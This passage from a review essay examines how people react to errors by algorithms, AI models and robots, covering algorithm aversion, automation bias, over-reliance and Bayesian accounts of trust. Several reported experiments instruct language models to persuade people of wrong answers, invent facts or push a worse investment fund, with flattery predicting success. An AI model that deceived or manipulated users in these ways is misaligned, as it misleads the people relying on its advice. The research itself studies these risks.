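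The belief was also of little use in the task itself. Participants' forecasts hardly improved in Study 2. They were off by an average of 29.1 percentiles over the first 15 students, when participants saw the true answer each time, and by 28.6 over the next ten. The model was off by about 22.6 throughout. Stronger support comes from an experiment by Berger and colleagues. When the algorithm could learn, reliance on it did not fall more than reliance on a human.

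If a machine can't learn, people may conclude that it will repeat its mistake. They would be right about a fixed formula, but a skilled person who does badly may only have had an off day, as Kim and colleagues argued.

There is evidence that people go further and attribute one machine's fault to other machines. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on errors in public services, such as miscalculated disability benefits. Participants who learned that an algorithm had failed were more ready to expect failure from another algorithm than those who learned that an official had failed were to expect it from another official. The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as all much alike, as they do members of a group they don't belong to. In a separate check, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group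 as various decision-makers, giving humans 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86.

Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies buy or build their systems separately, so there is little reason to expect the systems to share faults. They treat the spread of suspicion between systems as distinct from algorithm aversion, and it doesn't directly show that people expect the same algorithm to fail twice. But it does mean that one system's error may also reduce trust in others. For example, someone who catches one chatbot inventing a reference may start to doubt other chatbots.

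The last proposed cause is that a machine leaves people with nobody to blame. Renier and colleagues cite research in which patients preferred a doctor's recommendation to a computer's, partly because they could more easily shift responsibility onto a person. That gives people a reason to avoid a machine before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't follow that they will be angrier afterwards, and on the whole they seem to be less angry. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) report in *When Algorithms Fail* that consumers respond less negatively to a brand when an algorithm rather than a person caused the harm. Longoni and colleagues review similar findings on self-driving cars that hit pedestrians and on algorithms that discriminate.

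Researchers therefore need to measure blame and use separately. In the story about John, people held the algorithm less responsible than the human but were more willing to get rid of it. People who blame a person often hope that person will do better, whereas people who see a machine as faulty equipment can replace it without resenting it. If that is right, a survey of how angry people are about an AI model's errors could make them seem tolerant even as they stop using the model.

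## The case that people follow machine errors more often than they punish them

In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, participants saw the true answer after every forecast, which made the model's mistakes obvious. People who ask an AI model for advice seldom see the correct answer afterwards. Those who think people follow machine errors more often than they punish them argue that this difference matters, because most people start out trusting a machine, fail to recognise its mistakes and so act on them. Some people keep following it even after they have seen it fail.

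### Automation bias in the cockpit

The idea comes largely from aviation. As computers took over more of the flying, researchers worried that crews would stop checking the instruments themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid were better at monitoring than those with it.

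The students with the aid made two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't point it out. An error of commission is following the machine's recommendation despite better evidence against it. Some students followed the aid even when it contradicted other instruments that were always right. People can make both errors with language models. Someone who asks a model to list the risks in a contract makes an error of omission if they overlook a clause that the model left out, and an error of commission if they act on a risk that the model invented.

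Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's output without the checking that would have exposed its error. The term applies only when the person could have checked. In several of the newer experiments participants had no way to look up the answer, so their mistakes count as over-reliance but don't show the same carelessness. The newer experiments also study errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, so they don't show how often people miss what a language model fails to mention.

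### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people go on following a language model that keeps giving them wrong answers. In their first three experiments, psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make things up. They warned the students that the model might not always be correct.

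To give the assistant a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, two or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, and the researchers counted how many students it persuaded.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half the time and, as mentioned earlier, 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so the assistant's track record made almost no difference to how often students switched, even though they had some sense of it. On a seven-point scale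 of how often the assistant was wrong, they gave the one that always was a 4.0 and the one that never was a 3.0.

Experiment 3 made persuasion harder. For each of its 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), instead of one they felt unsure about, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the correct answers along the way. For about half of the students, they also replaced the conversation with a one-line message naming the assistant's answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer for the assistant's wrong one.

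| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount an assistant that had always been wrong. Of these students, 21% still followed it, which was not significantly more than the researchers would expect to switch by chance. Students without feedback followed the bad assistant about as often as the good one. The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance in groups of this size.

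The highest figure in the table, 67%, is for students who had feedback and a good assistant. By the fifth question, each of them had learned that two of the four earlier answers they had felt sure of were wrong, and that the assistant had been right about all four. It was reasonable to side with the assistant again, though this time it was wrong. Feedback helped students stop following a bad assistant, but it seems to have made them more likely to follow a good assistant's first mistake.

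Students relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 1, when the assistant disagreed with a student in the first conversation, students went with its answer 80% of the time in the group where it was always right, 77% where it was right half the time and 56% where it was always wrong. By the fourth conversation, these figures were 95%, 54% and 35%. In Experiment 2, where students got no feedback, the figures showed no consistent change. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust in a language model when they see it make errors, rather than gain trust when they see it succeed, although the rise from 80% to 95% suggests that a good record also builds some trust.

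The experiments without feedback may make people look more gullible than they usually are. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could partly tell good advisers from bad ones by noticing who agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by choosing the first four questions so that, in every group, each student had been wrong about two and the assistant disagreed with the student on two. Someone who is right only half the time will agree as often with a good adviser as with a bad one, provided their errors are unrelated. Most people are right more often than that about things they feel sure of, so in ordinary use they would learn a little more from whether an assistant agrees with them.

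The students could also tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the assistant persuaded students who received no feedback in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting a wrong answer did not make them warier later, perhaps because nobody confirmed that they had been right to resist.

### Giving up "I don't know"

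When people don't know the answer to a question, saying so is often the best response. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say so when an AI model is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

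In the first study, participants without the model declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the study again with wrong answers they had prepared in advance. In the repeat study, participants without the model declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

Studies 2 and 3 added financial stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Answering therefore paid off on average only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. People in Study 3 got a reminder of the stakes before every question.

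| | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |

People with access to the model were right much less often but felt much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

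The stakes made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the model on an average of about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and about 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3, which probably explains why they got more answers right. Even so, participants in Study 2 who had both the AI and the stakes lost their 10 cents on roughly four questions in five, while those who had the stakes but no AI lost it on about half. The researchers had predicted that access to the model would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined to answer, but found no sign of this in any study. In a final study, the advice appeared automatically. Without stakes, people declined 1% of the questions when they saw advice and 35% when they didn't. With stakes, they declined 7% and 39%.

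Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, nobody can explain these results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That seems too quick, because delegating can be sensible, given what a person knows, even when the tool turns out to be wrong. Someone whose experience suggests that AI models answer most factual questions correctly has good reason to stop saying "I don't know" once a model has given an answer. Their mistake was to assume that the model would be as good on obscure film details as on other things. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest one but often got the others right, so people who consulted one of them might well have answered more questions correctly than people working alone.

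Marcoccia and colleagues also describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and this continued even after the AI had made errors. Shaw and Nave call this effect "cognitive surrender", and neither paying people for accuracy nor putting them under time pressure removed it.

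### Choosing a person, following the machine

Much of the evidence for algorithm aversion concerns which adviser people choose, which can differ from whose advice they follow once they receive it. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations, with real money at stake, from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than the professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional.

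Kappes and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch, in that people preferred human advice but AI advice influenced them just as much. *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), an earlier study of the same question, measured preference and influence separately. Participants first said which kind of adviser they would like, then played an investment game for money over 26 or 32 rounds with advice from an AI or a human. The researchers measured how much of the advice they took.

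If this pattern is general, we can learn little about how people treat a machine's errors by asking whether they prefer advice from a human or a machine. Many people don't really choose, because an employer or a search engine has already put the AI's answer in front of them. But the pattern may not be general. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, summarises a meta-analysis of how people respond to advice from generative AI and from humans, which found a strong "human superiority effect".

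Seeing results may also affect how much people favour AI advice. In the financial experiments, participants favoured the AI's advice less strongly when they could watch how their investments were doing. According to the researchers, the results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations. A good investment can lose money for a while, so such feedback can make people distrust an adviser who has done nothing wrong.

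### Following a robot that has lost its way

In most of these experiments, people followed errors they couldn't see. Some participants in robot studies followed a machine even after watching it fail.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people interact with a guide robot. Half of them saw it perform badly as a guide. A few minutes later the researchers released artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm, and all 26 followed the robot. In further small studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

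Only 13 people were in the group that had seen the robot fail, so the result doesn't prove that earlier errors are harmless. Even if a fifth of the population would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about one time in twenty. The setting also seems to matter. CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, and that they began to question its directions when it made obvious errors during the evacuation, although some still obeyed. The researchers thought people had come to see the robot as an authority.

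In a larger study from the University of California, Merced, about 300 students followed a robot through a detailed virtual-reality copy of a real laboratory (Hong, 2026, reporting for the Korean news site Insight). On the way, the robot took two wrong turns and admitted each mistake. Then a simulated fire or shooting broke out, and the robot told the student to follow it. To make the danger feel real, the researchers added the smell of smoke and warm air from a heater in the fire scenario, and played recorded screams and breaking glass in the shooting scenario.

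Of the students, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The share was 69% when the robot looked human and 49% when it did not, and students who liked robots in general were more likely to follow. When the robot shut down, every student immediately escaped or hid, which suggests that they took the danger seriously and could find safety on their own. The study is closer to the original idea of automation bias than the experiments with quiz questions are, because the evidence that the robot was wrong was in the room. The researchers think that stress narrows people's attention and strengthens the urge to stick with others, which becomes dangerous when people treat an error-prone machine as a well-meaning companion.

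Two wrong turns may still have made people less willing to follow the robot. Perhaps 80% would have followed one that had never got lost. A wrong turn in a corridor is also a fairly mild error, and a robot that admits it has shown some ability to notice its own mistakes.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Merced study, did not depend on panic in the same way. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemy fighters from civilians, using images that left them uncertain, while a robot gave its opinion. According to UC Merced's summary (2024), about two thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that its abilities were limited and that it could be wrong.

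The research on robots is mixed. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially if it was expressive in conversation. In the Merced evacuation, people followed a robot more readily if it looked human. The two results are compatible, because a person can grow suspicious of a robot in conversation and still follow it in a fire.

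### Persuasion, difficulty and error rates

A sceptic could say that the experiments with language models were set up to make people fail. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to win the argument by any means, which is not how a model normally makes a mistake. The instruction clearly mattered, because in Experiment 3 the assistant persuaded 42% of students in conversation, while a one-line message with the same wrong answer persuaded only 17%. In an analysis of all four experiments, flattery at the start of a conversation predicted the model's success well, although it may not have caused it.

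Companies can also instruct a model to persuade people outside the laboratory. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. This is good evidence that AI advice designed to mislead people can succeed, but weaker evidence about how unintended errors affect them.

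Still, a model's ordinary mistakes are as fluent as its persuasive lies, so the two differ less than they seem to. The more important difference may be in how the model responds when a user pushes back. Even when instructed to persuade, the LLMs in Jones and colleagues' experiments backed down in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, compared with only 1 of the 1,467 where they defended a right one. A model without that instruction would probably back down more often, giving a sceptical user a better chance of finding the error.

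The questions were also unusually hard. Students in a trial run got 47% of Jones and colleagues' questions right, slightly worse than guessing, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions about things that few people remember. People who know little about a subject have good reason to accept help but will find it hard to judge. In Experiment 3, confidence did not fully protect people from following errors, but these were trick questions that students often got wrong while feeling confident. A nurse checking a familiar dose or a programmer reading code in a language they know well might do much better.

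The last complaint is that the advice in these experiments was wrong unrealistically often. If a model were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get four questions in a row wrong about six times in a million, and the habit of following its advice, which looks foolish in these experiments, would mostly serve users well. But real models' errors cluster on certain kinds of task, so someone working on one of those tasks may get several bad answers in a row without any sign that the model has become less reliable. Its reliability on other tasks would make them less inclined to check, much as it did for the students with the flight simulator's aid.

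Most of these experiments have no human adviser who makes the same errors, so they can't show that people are more forgiving of machines than of each other. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which LLMs were more persuasive than human advisers, is an exception. The comparison matters in the robot studies because many people in a smoke-filled building would probably also follow a security guard who had got lost twice on the way in.

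## The case that people respond to errors roughly as the evidence warrants

Someone who sees a machine and a person make the same error may react differently to each and still be reasoning well. They may have expected more of the machine, so its error gives them more reason to revise their opinion. They may also know the machine's record but only be guessing at the person's. If people usually reason this way, much of the apparent double standard should disappear when researchers compare similar advisers from whom people expect the same performance. People who keep following a bad adviser may have too little evidence that it is bad.

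### Advice before anyone has seen an error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave the same advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from people. If people were prejudiced against machines, they should have resisted the algorithm's advice from the start. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The weight of advice averaged 0.45 when the estimate came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from earlier participants. Both labels were true, because the algorithm only averaged those participants' guesses. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues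 also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

Another experiment used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Before seeing any forecasts, 403 people chose which forecast would decide their bonus. 88% chose the statistical model over another participant's forecast, but only 66% chose it over their own. So some of the reluctance in the earlier betting studies probably came from people's attachment to their own opinions.

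Logg and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict the research on algorithm aversion, because their participants had not seen the algorithm err. The experiments measure initial trust, so they can't show how much trust people lose after an error. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) comes closer to testing this. Its five experiments varied whether and how people saw the adviser's past performance, and people still mostly followed an algorithm's advice more than identical human advice.

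People can favour an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. The best weights would have been about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants' actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34, so they were right to favour the algorithm but underweighted it much more than they did the person. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm. With an algorithm's advice available, the professionals forecast less accurately than members of the public.

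### When the machine and the person have the same record

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion: When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?* reports experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. When they learned of only one forecaster's past error, aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. When they learned that both had made the same past error, they did not abandon the AI.

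The experiments also tested what people compare the AI's error with. Participants turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, but not simply because it did worse than they had expected. This would explain why people can reject a good model after seeing only the model's mistakes, since they are comparing its known record with a guess about the human that may be too generous. However, participants received information about past errors, which may have less effect than watching an adviser make a mistake and losing money as a result.

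Two experiments with repeated advice give some support. In *Algorithm aversion?* (Daschner and Obermaier, 2022), 389 people at a German university forecast demand for a product with advice from either "an algorithm" or "a colleague". The advice had an average error of 5.4%, 10.7% or 15.1%. In a trial run, people working alone had been off by about 10.7%. People gave the algorithm more weight than the colleague only when the advice had an average error of 10.7%, although the researchers had expected them to turn against an algorithm that was no better than they were. Their stated trust in the two did not differ.

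In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked people to predict river levels so that they could stack the right number of sandbags. The first piece of advice, from either an algorithm or a human expert, was very bad, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. People had started with similar expectations of both advisers, and their use of the algorithm's advice did not fall more than their use of the expert's. But the analysis included only 87 people. The estimated difference between the two falls was about 0.01 on the weight-of-advice scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.27 either way, so the study could easily have missed a considerably larger fall for the algorithm.

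In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied reactions to mistakes that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided another person after such a mistake much as they avoided the machine, both in an estimation task with a predictive model and in a reasoning task with a large language model.

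In contrast, Prahl and Van Swol found that participants reduced their use of a computer's advice more than a person's after the same bad forecast. But a larger drop for the computer can still be reasonable, depending on what people believed about each adviser beforehand.

### How one error can justify two different falls in trust

The following example is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a machine is either sound, in which case it gets 1% of answers wrong, or faulty, in which case it gets 40% wrong. The odds that it is sound are 95 to 5. A person is either good at the job, with 15% wrong, or poor at it, with 40% wrong, and the odds that they are good are 80 to 20. Each adviser now makes one error. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

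odds after the error = odds before × (error rate if sound or good / error rate if faulty or poor)

The odds that the machine is sound are 95/5 × 1/40 = 0.475, or a 32% chance. The odds that the person is good are 80/20 × 15/40 = 1.5, or a 60% chance.

| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy before the error | 97% | 80% |
| Chance of being sound or good, before | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of being sound or good, after | 32% | 60% |
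| Expected accuracy after the error | 73% | 75% |

The machine loses 24 points and the person loses 5, although they made the same error and the same reasoning applies to both. Someone with these beliefs would have chosen the machine before the errors and should now slightly prefer the person.

Most of the drop in the machine's expected accuracy comes from the assumption that a sound machine hardly ever errs, which makes a single error a strong sign of a fault. If sound machines got 10% of answers wrong, one error would lower expected accuracy only from 88.5% to about 85%, a smaller drop than the person's. The drop also depends on how common faulty machines are. If one machine in a thousand were faulty, instead of one in twenty, and sound machines again got 1% of answers wrong, one error would lower expected accuracy from 99% to 97.5%.

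People who expect high accuracy will lower that expectation sharply after an error only if they suspect that some machines have a lasting fault. If everyone knew that every machine made random errors 3% of the time, they would learn nothing new from an error and would still expect 97% accuracy.

People may well think about AI in this way. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, found that consumers believe AI makes fewer errors overall than humans but is more likely to make a severe one. This is close to the idea of a machine that usually works and occasionally fails badly, though it is not quite a belief that some machines are sound and others faulty.

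The assumption that one mistake means the whole system is broken suits a pocket calculator better than a multimodal model. Even the best models make frequent mistakes on some tasks, so a single mistake is weak evidence of a general fault, though it may be good evidence about similar tasks. Someone who sees a model miscount the eggs in a photograph should trust its counting less, but has little reason to doubt its French.

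The calculation also implies that a late error should matter less than an early one. If the machine in the table gave ten right answers before its first mistake, that mistake would lower its expected accuracy from 99% to about 98.5%. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments that partly fit this. An error soon after people started using an algorithm reduced their reliance on it substantially and persistently, while an error after long use reduced it less, and only temporarily. But the timing stopped mattering when users had more control over how they used the predictions, which the calculation doesn't explain.

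### What would still count as bias

If someone has the same beliefs about how often each adviser errs and how likely each is to be bad at the task, the same error should lower their trust in both equally. Any extra loss of trust in the machine would then be a bias against machines. Refusing to use the machine again after an error can also be a bias. In the example, if each adviser gives two right answers after its error, expected accuracy rises to 82% for the machine and 79% for the person. Someone with those beliefs who still prefers the person is ignoring evidence in the machine's favour.

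People sometimes have aims other than accuracy, so it can also be rational for them to choose the adviser they believe is less accurate. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who makes forecasts with an algorithm's help while the employer tries to judge the worker's skill. Skilled workers have better information of their own, so they disagree with the algorithm more often, and a worker who always agrees looks unskilled. In the model, workers therefore override the algorithm even when their own information is worse. This makes the forecasts less accurate, but it is rational for workers who worry about their reputation. It could happen in an office, but it can't explain much of what anonymous participants do when they bet for a bonus in an experiment.

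People's starting beliefs can be wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks that reliable machines never err will abandon a good one after a single error, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly. A researcher can also justify almost any reaction after the fact by assuming suitable beliefs. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to ask participants, before showing them any errors, how often they expect each adviser to err and how likely they think it is to be unreliable.

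### What the meta-analyses add

Reviews that pool many experiments can show whether people's preferences between AI and humans depend on what they think machines can do. They report the gap between average responses to AI and to humans as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. A positive value means that people favoured the AI, and by a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

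Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

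Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes on the responses of 76,142 consumers and compared cases where the AI performed worse than, as well as, or better than the human.

| | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Qin: AI seen as more capable, no personal treatment needed | 0.27 |
| Qin: all other cases | −0.50 |
| Zehnle: overall | −0.21 |
| Zehnle: AI performs worse | −0.53 |
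| Zehnle: AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| Zehnle: AI performs better | −0.11 |
| Zehnle: compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| Zehnle: compared with a non-expert | 0.01 |

People take capability into account. In both reviews, they responded better to AI when it was, or seemed to be, good at the task. The average preference for humans also disappeared when the human was not an expert. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes, also lists capability among the characteristics that affect whether people accept AI.

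But people still preferred the human when the AI performed equally well (an effect size of 0.23), and they did not clearly favour the AI even when it performed better. These results come from only 165 of the 440 effect sizes, because Zehnle and colleagues could not classify the AI's performance for the rest. People may also value a human expert for reasons other than accuracy, such as being able to ask questions.

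The role of personal treatment also fits poorly with the idea that people are just following the evidence. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the review by Qin and colleagues, attributes it to people's desire to see themselves as unique and their feeling that AI can't grasp their situation. That feeling may be right in therapy, but an AI that screens job applications might predict performance well whether or not applicants feel understood.

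Effects also vary widely around these averages. Qin and colleagues estimated that, even in conditions where they would expect people to favour AI, 80% of true effects lie between −0.14 and 0.67 after removing outliers, so some studies of those conditions should still find aversion. The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more when it was a physical robot, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance was strongest towards robots (−0.83), though from only 13 effect sizes.

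Attitudes seem to be changing as well. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. For judgments of competence and performance, the average in the later period was 0.02. People may have noticed that machines improved, but researchers may also have changed which tasks they study. Neither review covers much research on current models, since one includes studies only up to 2022 and the other only up to 2023.

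Both reviews give only indirect evidence about how people respond to errors. Many of the pooled studies measured whether people would accept an AI interviewer or trust a news article written by software, without showing them a mistake. If people's preferences follow capability in general, people probably also respond to evidence of incapability, but the reviews don't show whether they respond as much as the evidence warrants.

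### People who reject a better model or follow a bad one

The betting studies are hard to explain as sensible learning, because many people bet against a model they had just watched outperform a human. They had seen the human's results too, so they didn't have to guess how accurate the human was. Attachment to their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

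Familiarity doesn't fully explain the difference either. In the college admissions study by Tariq and colleagues, describing algorithms as the usual method removed more than half, but not all, of the gap between how seriously people rated an algorithm's mistake and a person's.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some students kept following an assistant that was always wrong, which raises the opposite difficulty for this view. Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount its advice, as the view predicts. Those who didn't see them had much less to go on, so their persistence is less surprising. But they had some sense that the assistant was unreliable and couldn't check its answers, so they had reason to give its advice less weight and did not.

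Some people stick with a machine even after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in the late 1990s, in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", an early kind of advisory software, than when the same argument came from a human. They did so even after seeing the system err. In one of Dijkstra's studies, according to Leffrang and colleagues, nearly 80% of participants wrongly agreed with a flawed system for criminal law. That would be a reasonable response to the evidence only if they had started with a very high opinion of the software.

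## Whether the same mistake costs an AI adviser more than a human one

Most of the experiments described so far varied more than whether a human or a machine gave the advice. In some, the machine's errors were smaller than the human's. In others, people trusted the machine more to begin with, or the participants themselves were the human "adviser". Any of these differences can make people look harsher or more lenient towards a machine than they really are.

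### What a clean test needs

For a fair comparison, the AI and the human have to make the same mistake. This is easy with numerical forecasts, because researchers can show every participant the same bad forecast and change only whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or a person. It is harder with conversations, since two advisers can defend the same wrong answer in very different ways. Participants also have to know whether their adviser is an AI or a person, and the human adviser has to be someone other than the participant. In most of the betting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the human was the participant.

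Researchers also need to measure what people do with an adviser, because the results of Renier and colleagues and of Kappes and colleagues show that this can differ from what people say.

Equal starting trust is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that people give an AI's advice a weight of 0.50 before an error and 0.40 after it, and a human's advice 0.30 before and 0.22 after. The AI's weight falls more in absolute terms (0.10 against 0.08) but less in proportion (a fifth against over a quarter). Neither measure is obviously the right one. A safer design uses advisers whom people trust equally at the start, or first builds up trust in both with the same run of good advice.

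*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which 291 people in the United States saw social media posts supposedly checked by either AI or human fact-checkers. They trusted the two about equally, but thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and humans better at piecing together evidence. An error over wording would probably surprise them more if the AI made it, and that could justify a larger loss of trust, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. A well-controlled test can therefore show that the same mistake reduces trust in an AI more than in a human, but it can't show by itself that people are being unfair.

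### An LLM and a stranger with the same record

Jones and colleagues compared LLM and human advisers directly in their fourth experiment. The 263 people who received advice discussed five questions by text message, either with OpenAI's GPT-5 or with another participant. They had felt sure of their answers to these questions, but half of those answers were wrong. The adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or only two, and participants saw the correct answer each time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right half the time. Human advisers had the same instructions as the LLM and had to argue for the answer the researchers assigned, which was often not the one they believed.

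Across all conversations, participants agreed with the LLM 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The table covers only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant.

| Participants persuaded | LLM | Human |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 83% | 50% |
| Last conversation, after four right answers | 90% | 51% |
| Last conversation, after two right and two wrong | 55% | 45% |

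An LLM that had been wrong half the time persuaded about as many people as a human who had always been right. Being wrong half the time, rather than always right, lowered the share of people the LLM persuaded by 35 percentage points. For the human, the drop was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. People therefore followed the AI more, but its errors also put them off more. A study could conclude that people favour either adviser, depending on whether it measured how often they followed each one or how much errors reduced that.

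The 35-point gap includes both the penalty for one LLM's errors and the credit the other earned by being right four times. Separating the two requires knowing how persuasive the LLM was before it had any record. The 83% in the table is too high a starting point, because the advisers defended the right answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. In the half-right group, where the chance of being right was the same in both conversations, the LLM persuaded 74% of people at first. A perfect record raised that figure to 90% and a half-right record lowered it to 55%, so the credit and the penalty were about the same size. Human advisers started at 50%, and neither record changed that much. Jones and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the LLM's gain was less certain when they included all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the adviser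 was right.

Jones and colleagues suggest two reasons why a good record did so little for the human advisers. People may see an LLM as more consistent, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to what it will do next. The human advisers may also have defended their right answers too badly to get credit for them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Human advisers said something false in 35% of the conversations in which they had the right answer, compared with 5% for the LLM. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the LLM's.

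Participants knew each adviser only as "an advisor" and weren't told whether it was a person. Of those who had talked to the LLM, 94% recognised it as an AI. Of those who had talked to a person, 53% thought it was an AI, which is close to chance. The human advisers persuaded about half of their participants, whether or not those participants took them for AI. This is weak evidence that labelling an adviser as AI matters little, because participants formed these beliefs themselves, possibly after deciding how good the advice was. The experiment is informative about how an LLM's record affects its influence, but it compares an LLM that argues fluently with untrained strangers, so it can't show whether people treat the same mistake differently when it comes from an AI.

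### The same wrong grade from an AI and a colleague

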